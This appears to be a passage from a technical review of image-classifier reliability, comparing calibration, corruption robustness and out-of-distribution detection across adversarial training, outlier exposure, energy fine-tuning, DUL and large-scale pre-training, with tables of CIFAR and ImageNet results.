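Studies of calibration seem to contradict each other. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench, most of them trained on CIFAR-10, with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The robust models were consistently less overconfident on clean images and on every type of corruption. Yet Croce and colleagues measured an average ECE of 21% for models trained against $L_\infty$ attacks and 4% for an ordinary model.

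Both can hold because Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence $o$ as the average confidence on wrong answers only. Underconfidence $u$ is the average shortfall from 100% on right answers. The two combine as follows:

$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} = o \cdot P(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot P(\text{right})$$

ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of this difference. Take two invented models:

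| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 98% | 80% | +2 points |
| Robust | 85% | 65% | 40% | −24 points |

The robust model is half as overconfident by this definition, but its calibration is far worse because its confidence in its many right answers is much too low. Croce and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For most of them, the best temperature was below 1, so their confidences had to go up. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration gap between robust and ordinary models. Models trained against $L_2$ attacks were sometimes better calibrated than the ordinary one, but this advantage disappeared after temperature scaling.

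Grabinski and colleagues also claim better calibration for the robust CIFAR-10 models, with an average ECE of 0.19 on clean images against 0.67 for the ordinary models. The 0.19 agrees well with RobustBench. The 0.67 cannot be a standard ECE, because a network that is right about 95% of the time could only reach it with an average confidence of around 30%, and the paper describes these networks as highly confident. Elsewhere they qualify the claim, noting that robust models are not always better calibrated on clean data. The direction is less certain on ImageNet, where Grabinski and colleagues report a lower ECE for robust models and Hesse and colleagues report a slightly higher calibration error.

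On clean CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 93.3% after ordinary training and 88.5% after adversarial training. Under a PGD attack, the ordinary network's AUROC dropped to 27.8%, because the attack keeps raising the loss after the answer has become wrong and so produces very confident mistakes. The robust network's AUROC under the attack was 96.4%. Robust models were worse than ordinary ones at separating right answers from wrong ones when images were altered by fog or by changes in brightness, contrast or saturation. Training on noise also hurts performance on fog and contrast changes, so the cause may be the same dependence on broad patterns of light and dark, although Grabinski and colleagues did not test this.

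### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a network has low confidence on familiar images, its confidence has less room to fall on unfamiliar ones. Croce and colleagues used MSP to separate CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, house numbers and textures. Models trained against $L_\infty$ attacks had a lower AUROC than an ordinary model. Extra training data improved the ordinary model's detection but didn't help the robust models as much. Models trained against $L_2$ attacks did about as well as the ordinary model, and one that was also trained on attacked outliers did better.

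The damage to out-of-distribution detection therefore depends on the type of attack used in training. Lower clean accuracy is a plausible reason for the damage. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) name it as a weakness of adversarial training for detection in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* In their tests with eight sets of unfamiliar images, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 73.5%. A vision transformer with ordinary training had 97.5%, but the architectures differ, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to adversarial training.

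### Attacks on the detector itself

The high score of the ordinary transformer holds only while nobody is trying to defeat it. An attacker can alter an unfamiliar image to raise its confidence, so that the detector accepts it, or alter a familiar one to lower its confidence, so that the detector rejects it. Neither attack has to change the predicted class. Azizmalayeri and colleagues applied PGD directly to the detection score, with a budget of 8/255. The AUROC values on CIFAR-10 were:

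| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained classifier, MSP | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

An AUROC of 0.2% means that almost every unfamiliar image now scores as more familiar than almost every real CIFAR-10 image. Attacking both sets is a harsh test, because the attacker can alter both images in a pair to reverse their ranking. The column for unfamiliar images is more relevant to a system that must reject such inputs, and the transformer does much worse than guessing there too. Adversarially training the classifier helps under attack but is not enough, because its training data includes no unfamiliar images.

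Earlier defences had looked stronger because their developers tested them with attacks on the classifier rather than the detector. One of them, OSAD, had a detection AUROC of 81.3% under distortions designed to change the predicted class, but 54.4% under distortions aimed at the detector.

ATD, the method of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, trains a separate network to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A robust classifier first extracts features from each image. The detector then trains on attacked familiar images, attacked food photographs, and artificial outlier features from a generator trained to fool it. ATD scores about 3 points below the transformer without an attack and far above it under attack. It is less robust on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC falls from 87.7% to 55.3%, only slightly better than guessing, when both familiar and unfamiliar images are attacked.

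## Training on outliers: detecting unfamiliar inputs against generalizing to altered ones

ATD learned to reject unfamiliar inputs partly from food photographs, which belong to none of the classes it has to recognise. Developers can also use such outliers in ordinary training, without an attacker. They add a large set of images from outside the known classes, without needing to label them, and train the network to respond to them differently. This can greatly improve OOD detection, but it may also make the network less accurate on altered images of the known classes.

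### Two losses for outliers

Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability when it sees an outlier. For labelled images $x$, outliers $\tilde{x}$ and $K$ classes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\tilde{x})\Big]$$

The left term is the usual cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outlier term. Suppose a network trained to classify cats, dogs and horses produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photo of a chair. The outlier term is then 1.41. Its minimum is $\log 3 = 1.10$, which it reaches when all three probabilities are equal. After training, the detector rejects images with a low MSP.

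Energy-based training uses a different score, the energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)$$

The logits (3, 1, 1) and (5, 3, 3) give the same softmax probabilities, but their energies are −3.24 and −5.24. The energy therefore contains information about the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Familiar images should have low energy and outliers high energy, so fine-tuning adds a penalty whenever an image is on the wrong side of a margin:

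$$\max\big(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}}\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(\tilde{x})\big)^2$$

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, set the margins at −25 for familiar images and −7 for outliers. (They are a different team from the one that built OpenOOD v1.5.)

The gradient of the energy penalty on an outlier with respect to logit $k$ is $2\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)\,p_k$, so each step pushes a logit down in proportion to its probability. If the network calls a chair "cat" with 90% probability and "dog" with 5%, the push on the cat logit is 18 times as strong. This flattens the probabilities, although in principle the network could satisfy the penalty by lowering all its logits equally, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that energy fine-tuning also tends to make the network uncertain about outliers.

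### How uncertainty reaches altered images

Both methods change weights that the network also uses for familiar images. If an outlier and a familiar image produce similar internal features, making the network less certain about one will make it less certain about the other.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats' features, and a detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of only 53.7%. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. If we train it to be uncertain about dogs, it has to either learn that difference or become less certain about cats. Even if it learns the difference from clean images, noise or blur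 may hide it, so the network seems most likely to become uncertain about altered cats.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far the uncertainty spread after energy fine-tuning. They used the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0 for a completely certain prediction and $\log K$ for equal probabilities (2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred). One of their outlier sets was ImageNet-RC, a shrunken copy of ImageNet. The other was TIN-597, a set of outliers introduced with OpenOOD v1.5. The average entropy on altered images of known classes was:

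| Known classes | Outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 0.11 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 0.92 | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 0.92 | 1.15 |

The uncertainty does spread, but how much depends heavily on the outliers.

### The "sensitive-robust" theorem

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about this conflict for detectors that use the MSP. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ for the outlier term of the loss, without its weight. Then

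$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{altered}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]}_{\text{cross-entropy on altered images}} \;\ge\; C \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\sqrt{2\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} - \log K\big)} \;-\; 2d$$

Here $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the particular network, and $d$ measures how differently networks can behave on the two sets of images. As the network becomes more uncertain about unfamiliar images, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ approaches its minimum of $\log K$ and the square root shrinks, which raises the lower limit on the loss for altered images.

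The total variation distance between the probabilities that two networks assign to an image is half the sum of the absolute differences. It runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. $d$ is the largest value, over all pairs of networks of the same design, of the average distance on the altered images minus the average distance on the unfamiliar images.

The proof has three steps:

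1. If the outlier loss is near its minimum, the probabilities on unfamiliar images are nearly equal.
2. If $d$ is small, the probabilities on altered images must be nearly equal too.
3. Nearly equal probabilities are far from the correct answer, so the cross-entropy on altered images is high.

The algebra is sound, but the theorem gives only a weak lower bound on cross-entropy. With ten classes and labels that are certain, the proof gives a $C$ of at most 0.8. Even with a perfect outlier loss and $d = 0$, the bound is therefore at most 0.8, compared with a cross-entropy of 2.30 for a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. Once $d$ reaches 0.4, the bound is zero or less, which is uninformative because cross-entropy is never negative.

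Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ should be limited because unfamiliar images are very diverse and some closely resemble familiar or altered ones, and they show examples from large benchmarks. But $d$ compares averages over whole sets, so a few similar pairs are not enough to keep it small.

Assuming a small $d$ raises a bigger problem. A network that does both jobs well labels altered images correctly and confidently, and gives every class equal probability on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a copy of this network has its outputs rearranged, so that "cat" becomes "dog", "dog" becomes "horse" and so on. The two networks agree perfectly on unfamiliar images, because all the probabilities are equal, but disagree almost completely on altered ones. This pair alone makes $d$ close to 1. A small $d$ therefore requires that no network of this design can do both jobs, which is most of what a proof of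 an unavoidable trade-off would have to establish.

The theorem also bounds cross-entropy, not accuracy. Suppose a network always assigns 11% probability to the correct class and about 9.9% to each of the nine others. Its cross-entropy is 2.21 and it is badly underconfident, but its predictions are always correct.

On CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning with ImageNet-RC raised the entropy of predictions on altered images by about 2.5, while fine-tuning with TIN-597 raised it by only 0.2. Yet accuracy under noise fell by similar amounts, from 56.0% to 48.1% with ImageNet-RC and to 50.0% with TIN-597. So something other than flatter probabilities must cause much of the lost accuracy, such as changes to the features themselves.

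### The cost on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a large Wide ResNet. They measured robustness as accuracy on test images with added Gaussian noise, and detection as the average FPR95 over six sets of unfamiliar images. With ImageNet-RC as the outliers, the averages over five runs were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
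| No outliers, energy score | 96.11% | 87.35% | 32.45% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| POEM | 94.32% | 78.89% | 3.32% |
| WOODS | 96.01% | 80.14% | 7.12% |
| SCONE | 95.96% | 78.80% | 7.02% |
| DUL | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |

A model trained with outlier exposure, which Zhang and colleagues call entropy regularization, accepts far fewer unfamiliar images but loses almost 15 points of accuracy under noise. Accuracy on clean images barely changes, so a developer who checked only that and the detection score would miss the drop. Lowering the weight of the outlier loss makes the drop smaller but detection somewhat worse.

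POEM is an energy-based method that searches a pool of 400,000 outliers for the 50,000 most useful ones, which tend to lie close to the familiar images. WOODS and SCONE come from work on "wild" data, the unlabelled mixture of inputs that a system receives in use. SCONE is designed to balance detection against accuracy on altered images, and to use such images in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues gave it none, to match the conditions of the other methods, so their comparison doesn't show how well it can strike that balance. Its 78.80% is a fair result only for a developer who has outliers but no altered images from real use.

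The detection scores somewhat overstate the performance of every method that trains on outliers, because two of the six test sets consist of resized images, which OpenOOD v1.5 excludes as too easy. In one run, DUL wrongly accepted none of the images in those two sets but 15.6% of the images of scenes.

Noise is also one of the corruptions on which outlier exposure does most harm. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rates were:

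| Training | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | JPEG | Fog | Contrast | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 53.4% | 42.4% | 18.6% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 23.6% |
| Outlier exposure, ImageNet-RC | 67.2% | 82.0% | 21.4% | 11.4% | 17.0% | 32.4% |
| Outlier exposure, TIN-597 | 65.7% | 52.0% | 41.3% | 10.6% | 16.4% | 30.0% |
| DUL, ImageNet-RC | 53.5% | 42.8% | 18.7% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 23.7% |

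Outlier exposure nearly doubles the error on glass blur with one set of outliers and more than doubles the error on JPEG compression with the other. It hardly changes the error on fog and slightly reduces it on contrast. A general increase in uncertainty would not obviously produce this pattern. The JPEG result also appears on CIFAR-100, where energy fine-tuning raised the error from 44.9% to 73.3% with TIN-597 but only to 49.3% with ImageNet-RC. The TIN-597 images may contain compression artifacts that the CIFAR images lack, so the network learns to treat them as a sign of an outlier. Training on the same outliers without compression would test this.

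As Zhang and colleagues describe it, ImageNet-RC contains all 1,000 classes and all 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, along with cats, frogs, trucks and ships, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. If nobody removed these images, the network was trained to classify CIFAR-10 dogs as dogs but to give completely uncertain predictions for ImageNet dogs. It could only do both by relying on subtle differences between the two datasets, which a corruption can easily disturb. Part of the measured trade-off would then come from the choice of outlier set. The overlap can't explain the whole trade-off, because outlier exposure with TIN-597 still lowered accuracy under noise to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and the loss on CIFAR-100 was about 10 points with either set.

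### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues propose Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), which relies on distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from classes that are hard to tell apart, as in a blurry photograph that could show a cat or a dog. Distributional uncertainty comes from an input unlike the training data.

An ordinary softmax output has no separate place for distributional uncertainty. DUL therefore uses the network's outputs as the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is the average over that distribution:

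$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K}$$

For cat, dog and horse, the parameters (90, 5, 5) and (1.8, 0.1, 0.1) both give "cat" a probability of 90%. The first set adds up to 100, which concentrates the distribution tightly around 90%, 5% and 5%, while the second adds up to only 2, which spreads the distribution widely and means high distributional uncertainty. A network can therefore mark an input as unfamiliar without changing its class probabilities.

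An earlier method, DPN, also used Dirichlet distributions but trained the model to output the parameters (1, 1, 1) for outliers, which makes the classes equally likely as well. With ImageNet-RC as the outlier set, DPN did better than most other methods on CIFAR-10, reaching 85.5% accuracy under noise and an FPR95 of 4.3%, but with TIN-597 its accuracy under noise fell to 79.2%.

DUL starts from a trained network and fine-tunes it. On each outlier it tries to raise the distributional uncertainty $h$ above its original value $h_0$ by a margin $m$, while keeping the predicted probabilities $p$ close to the original ones, $p_0$. For a weight of 1 on the usual cross-entropy, and with the norm that Zhang and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the objective is

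$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\lambda \max(0,\, h_0 + m - h) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)\Big]$$

The KL divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are equal. The detector then uses $h$, so the network's class probabilities no longer have to indicate uncertainty.

The term that keeps the probabilities fixed seems to account for most of DUL's benefit. When Zhang and colleagues added it to ordinary energy fine-tuning, accuracy under noise rose from 79.03% to 87.45%, FPR95 rose from 3.61% to 6.17%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. These results are close to DUL's, even though this method uses no Dirichlet distribution. The term is compatible with energy fine-tuning because the energy can change while the probabilities stay the same. When they added the term to outlier exposure, accuracy under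 noise recovered to 87.41%, but FPR95 rose to 29.56%, because outlier exposure can only mark an image as unfamiliar by changing its probabilities, which the added term prevents.

These experiments give better evidence of the conflict's source than the theorem does. A detector has to disturb the class probabilities if it uses them to measure unfamiliarity, but not if it uses a separate score. However, DUL's fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 used a learning rate of 0.00005, compared with 0.001 for outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning. Smaller steps keep a network closer to its original state, so part of DUL's advantage may come from the lower learning rate.

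DUL also doesn't change the network's confidence on unfamiliar images. If the original network classified a chair as a cat with 90% confidence, the new one should still do so, and the user can tell that the image is unfamiliar only from the separate score.

### A much smaller conflict on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 ImageNet classes as the known ones and the other 800 as outliers. They used a ResNet-18 and averaged over three runs:

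| Method | Accuracy under noise | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 74.84% | 58.23% |
| No outliers, energy score | 74.84% | 51.94% |
| Outlier exposure | 74.75% | 53.62% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 73.31% | 59.73% |
| WOODS | 74.98% | 51.71% |
| SCONE | 74.91% | 52.52% |
| DUL | 75.59% | 49.14% |

The conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs and generalizing to altered ones nearly disappears. Outlier exposure lowers accuracy under noise by 0.1 points, but over all 15 corruptions it slightly reduces the error, from 57.9% to 57.1%. WOODS improves both measures over the MSP baseline. However, the untouched network has almost the same FPR95 when it uses the energy score, so the gain seems to come from the scoring rule and not from the outliers.

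There are two possible explanations. One is that the outliers here come from the same collection as the known classes but belong to none of them, so the network gets no contradictory labels and can't use image style as a shortcut. The other is that training on outliers may not change the network enough to harm it, since it also does much less for detection on this dataset. Energy fine-tuning makes detection worse than the energy score alone, and DUL improves on that score by less than 3 points.

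### Why two other experiments disagree

Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using TIN-597 and an outlier weight of 0.5, and averaged the results over three runs. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar images, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But it lowered accuracy by over 10% under covariate shift, which they tested with CIFAR-10-C and two other collections of the same kinds of object, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell, so part of the loss is not specific to altered images.

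The PixMix experiments give a different picture. Hendrycks and colleagues included outlier exposure among their comparisons, with these results in percent (only for AUROC is higher better):

| Dataset and training | Corruption error | Error under attack | Calibration error, corrupted | OOD detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 26.4 | 91.3 | 22.7 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 25.1 | 92.9 | 13.0 | 98.4 |
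| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 50.0 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | 51.5 | 97.2 | 15.2 | 90.3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure slightly reduced errors on corrupted images for CIFAR-10 and slightly increased them for CIFAR-100. Both differences are small, so outlier exposure probably had little effect on corruption robustness in these tests. However, it cut the calibration error on corrupted images by around half. Networks tend to be overconfident on such images, so some extra uncertainty is useful there. The spread of uncertainty that counts as a drawback in the theorem can therefore improve calibration.

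The test images may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because all three groups used CIFAR-10-C. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain photographs from ImageNet, as does TIN-597, so Li and colleagues partly tested their network on the style of image they had trained it to give uncertain predictions on. The headline figures of Zhang and colleagues come from noise alone, which exaggerates the average harm, but their error over all 15 corruptions still rose by 6 to 9 points.

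A lower weight on the outlier loss could also explain the milder result of Hendrycks and colleagues. They do not state their weight, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.5, as did Li and colleagues. Training length is a less likely cause, since Hendrycks and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, as did Li and colleagues.

The choice of outliers seems the best explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues used 300,000 varied photographs scraped from the internet, while the other two groups used shrunken ImageNet photographs. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the outlier set, the loss of accuracy under noise on CIFAR-10 halved, and much of the remaining loss shifted to a different corruption. But the three groups also used different networks, and none compared the scraped photographs with the ImageNet ones under the same conditions, so this remains a hypothesis.

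Li and colleagues conclude more generally that a classifier with only known classes to choose from is unsuited to detecting unknown ones. Being unsure which known label fits an input is different from the input being unfamiliar. Adding an extra class for "anything else" only partly solves the problem. The researchers trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It classified bottles and cans as "anything else" but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. The result on handwritten digits suggests that outlier exposure has a milder form of the same weakness.

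### Which altered images should a system reject?

Researchers disagree about whether a system should classify altered images at all. This report has so far assumed that it should, by treating a loss of accuracy on them as a drawback.

Li and colleagues argue that in many applications a system should cope with mild changes, such as noisy photographs, images from another hospital, or typed digits after training on handwritten ones, and not merely flag them as different. They add that designers build networks and augmentations so that such changes don't affect the prediction. Using the same prediction to detect the changes works against that design.

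Full-spectrum detection scores detectors according to this view, penalizing them for rejecting altered images of familiar classes, such as a foggy photograph of a dog. The standard test leaves altered images out of the detection score, so it can give a high score to a network that is uncertain about everything except clean photographs.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite position for medical images. The researchers trained classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones on photographs without rulers, ink marks or colour charts, then counted photographs with ink or colour charts as out-of-distribution. A pen mark doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, so this is covariate shift. But such artifacts make the classifier less accurate, and the records accompanying an image don't mention them,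 so only a detector that analyses the image can find them.

Their results also show that such a detector can work better on some artifacts than on others. The Mahalanobis score, a common score based on distances between features, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. Anthony and colleagues found that artifacts resembling the lesion in colour were easier to detect with most of the 40 methods they tested, which included outlier exposure. They suggest that changes of colour fall mostly along directions in which the network's features already vary a lot, and many scores give those directions little weight. A hospital that relied on such a detector might reject a photograph with red ink and accept a similar one with black ink, for reasons unrelated to the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

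The two positions conflict less in practice than in their definitions, because one score can serve both if it ranks clean images highest, altered ones in the middle and unknown classes lowest. For example, if clean cats score 0.95, noisy cats 0.6 and house numbers 0.2, a threshold of 0.4 accepts the noisy cats, as Li and colleagues want, and a threshold of 0.8 rejects them, as Anthony and colleagues want. If outlier training lowers the scores of noisy cats to the level of house numbers, no threshold can accept the noisy cats and reject the house numbers.

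DUL may not avoid this. Zhang and colleagues count accuracy on all noisy images, whether or not the detector would have accepted them. They found that DUL's distributional uncertainty rose steadily as they added noise, from −21.2 on clean images to −14.6 at the highest noise level (higher values mean more uncertainty). The detector might therefore reject many of the noisy images that the classifier labels correctly. Finding out would require a full-spectrum test.

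The right threshold depends on how often the model is wrong on altered images and how bad a mistake is compared with asking a person. If a wrong answer is as bad as asking a person five times, the system should hand any group of images with an error rate above 20% to a person. In the CIFAR-10 noise test, the ordinary network and DUL have error rates of about 12%, so they should answer. The network with outlier exposure has an error rate of 27%, so it should hand the noisy images to a person. If a wrong answer is as bad as asking a person ten times, the limit falls to 10% and all three should hand them over.

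## Pre-training, scale and fine-tuning: when the axes rise together

The methods discussed so far mostly change how a network trains on a given set of labelled images. Many developers instead start from a network already trained on a much larger collection (pre-training) and then continue training it on their own classes (fine-tuning). Pre-training can improve clean accuracy, corruption robustness and OOD detection together, but it improves calibration less reliably.

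### Better features and the level of confidence

A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer computes the logits from them. Suppose these features place cats and dogs 4 units apart, with the decision boundary halfway between them. Heavy noise that moves an image by 3 units can then push a cat across the boundary. If pre-training moves the two classes 10 units apart, the boundary is 5 units away and the same noise can't change the prediction. The wider gap also leaves more room for unfamiliar images to land far from both classes, where a detector can identify them.

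Pre-training on many classes may also help detection because a network that has already learned to classify dogs has features that separate them from cats, even if its final classes don't include dogs. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no such features.

A network's confidence depends on the scale of its logits as well as the quality of its features. Suppose pre-training raises accuracy on foggy photographs from 60% to 75% and average confidence from 70% to 90%. The network is now more accurate but less well calibrated, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy has grown from 10 points to 15.

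### Nine measures on 326 models

Hesse and colleagues' study of 326 ImageNet models is the broadest test of whether such properties improve together. It covers nine measures: clean accuracy, three relative accuracies (on attacked, corrupted and restyled images), calibration error, class balance, object focus, shape bias and the number of parameters. Class balance is high when accuracy and confidence vary little from class to class. Object focus is high when replacing an image's background with one from another class lowers a network's accuracy only slightly.

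The calibration error is the geometric mean of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error. The adaptive error covers the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, not just the top one. Most of those probabilities are close to zero, so their average error is tiny and the combined values are often below 0.01.

Hesse and colleagues find that most of the properties they measured rise together, and conclude that there are only a few trade-offs among them. More accurate models tend to be more robust to attacks and restyling, to rely more on shape and to have more even accuracy across classes. Object focus correlates strongly with every other measure except calibration error.

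Calibration error is the main exception. It has a statistically significant rank correlation only with accuracy on restyled images, class balance and shape bias. With 326 models, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough for significance at the 5% level, so its correlations with the other measures must be very close to zero. Many of the models are variants of one another, so the true threshold is probably somewhat higher. Older studies found that more accurate networks were worse calibrated. Hesse and colleagues could reproduce most of the conflicting results by using similar pools of models, so the disagreement seems to come from the choice of models.

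The same dependence appears within their own collection of models. Among convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, models that resist attacks better tend to keep less of their accuracy on corrupted images, while among Transformers the correlation is positive. Across all the models, the correlation is not significant, and the negative correlation disappears among convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger edition of ImageNet. A developer choosing between two convolutional networks could therefore face a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness that the overall correlation does not show.

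The study did not include OOD detection, so it cannot show whether robustness, calibration and detection improve together. It provides good evidence that several kinds of accuracy improve together and that calibration is largely independent of them.

### Matched comparisons

Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of models that differ mainly in their training. An asterisk marks a difference with p < 0.05. Scores on the three kinds of altered images are again relative to clean accuracy.

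| Measure | ImageNet → ImageNet-21k (16 Transformers) | Supervised → self-supervised, then fine-tuned (25 models) | Supervised → vision-language (24 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.81 → 0.84* | 0.81 → 0.84* | 0.81 → 0.74* |
| Attacked images | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.16 → 0.24* | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| Corrupted images | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Restyled images | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.58 → 0.73* | 0.56 → 1.00* |
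| Calibration error | 0.0046 → 0.0027* | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.0044 → 0.0337* |
| Class balance | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.79 → 0.81* | 0.79 → 0.90* |
| Shape bias | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.35 → 0.56* |

A larger training set comes closest to improving everything. Accuracy on corrupted images, calculated by multiplying the relative score by clean accuracy, rose from about 56% to 63%, and calibration error fell by two fifths. Convolutional networks improved similarly, with calibration error falling from 0.0048 to 0.0026. However, Transformers became slightly less resistant to attack, though this was significant only at p < 0.2.

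In self-supervised pre-training, a network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, these models did better than their supervised counterparts on every measure of accuracy, but their calibration error was slightly higher. That difference is not significant, so the safest reading is that calibration did not improve. Hesse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in accuracy to the larger datasets that self-supervised training usually involves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training without labels.

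Freezing the self-supervised network and training only a new final layer reverses the pattern. In 13 comparisons, clean accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.75 and relative accuracy under attack from 0.20 to 0.10, while calibration error improved from 0.0047 to 0.0029 (p < 0.1).

Training on more images does not always improve robustness to corruption. Semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled images, raised clean accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82 but lowered relative accuracy on corrupted images from 0.58 to 0.45. This result comes from 13 pairs at p < 0.2, which is too weak to support Hesse and colleagues' description of corruption robustness as clearly impaired. The drop is still large enough to be worth checking for in any particular model.

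### Detection measured beside the other axes

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured calibration, accuracy on altered inputs and OOD detection on the same models. Its image models are vision transformers with about 22, 87 or 325 million parameters. They were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k or on JFT, a private Google collection of up to 4 billion images, and then fine-tuned on each task.

Plex adds two extensions to the plain transformer. One is an ensemble whose members share most of their weights. The other is a final layer that estimates how ambiguous each image's label is. For detection, Tran and colleagues used MSP without any tuning on unfamiliar images. The AUROC was:

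| Model and pre-training set | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers | ImageNet against Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Plex, JFT | 95.7% | 86.4% | 88.2% | 77.3% |
| Medium Plex, JFT | 97.5% | 90.6% | 92.5% | 80.1% |
| Large Plex, JFT | 98.8% | 95.4% | 93.8% | 83.1% |
| Large Plex, ImageNet-21k | 98.3% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 84.2% |
| No extensions, JFT | 98.6% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 82.8% |

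Out-of-distribution detection improves with model size in every column. Larger models were also consistently more accurate on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and other altered versions of ImageNet, so robustness and detection improved together with scale. The extensions added 0.2 to 2.5 points of AUROC in these tests, much less than the gain from switching from the small model to the large one.

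Calibration also improved with size and with the larger pre-training set, but here the extensions mattered more. They roughly halved the ECE on familiar images, where it was already below 2.5%, and reduced it by about 3 points on altered ones. Among language models, a medium-sized Plex was on average better calibrated than a large model without extensions.

Tran and colleagues then tested how well a model's pre-training loss predicts its later results. Lower loss went with better results on most tasks, and its absolute correlation with detection AUROC was 0.99. The exceptions were ECE and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. This agrees with the study of 326 models, although a correlation near 1 is less surprising here because the Plex models are closely related and vary widely in size.

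The large model was not always better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones either. On ImageNet, the AUROC for this rose only from 86.7% for the small model to 87.7% for the large one. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 93.6% to 89.2%. But these models get more than 99% of CIFAR-10 right, so each CIFAR-10 figure depends on fewer than 100 mistakes and may be unstable.

A larger model also tends to be a better use of computation than an ensemble. Moving up one model size takes about four times as much computation, roughly the same as running an ensemble of four smaller models, and the larger single models tended to do better than these ensembles on Tran and colleagues' combined reliability score.

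### Limits of pre-training

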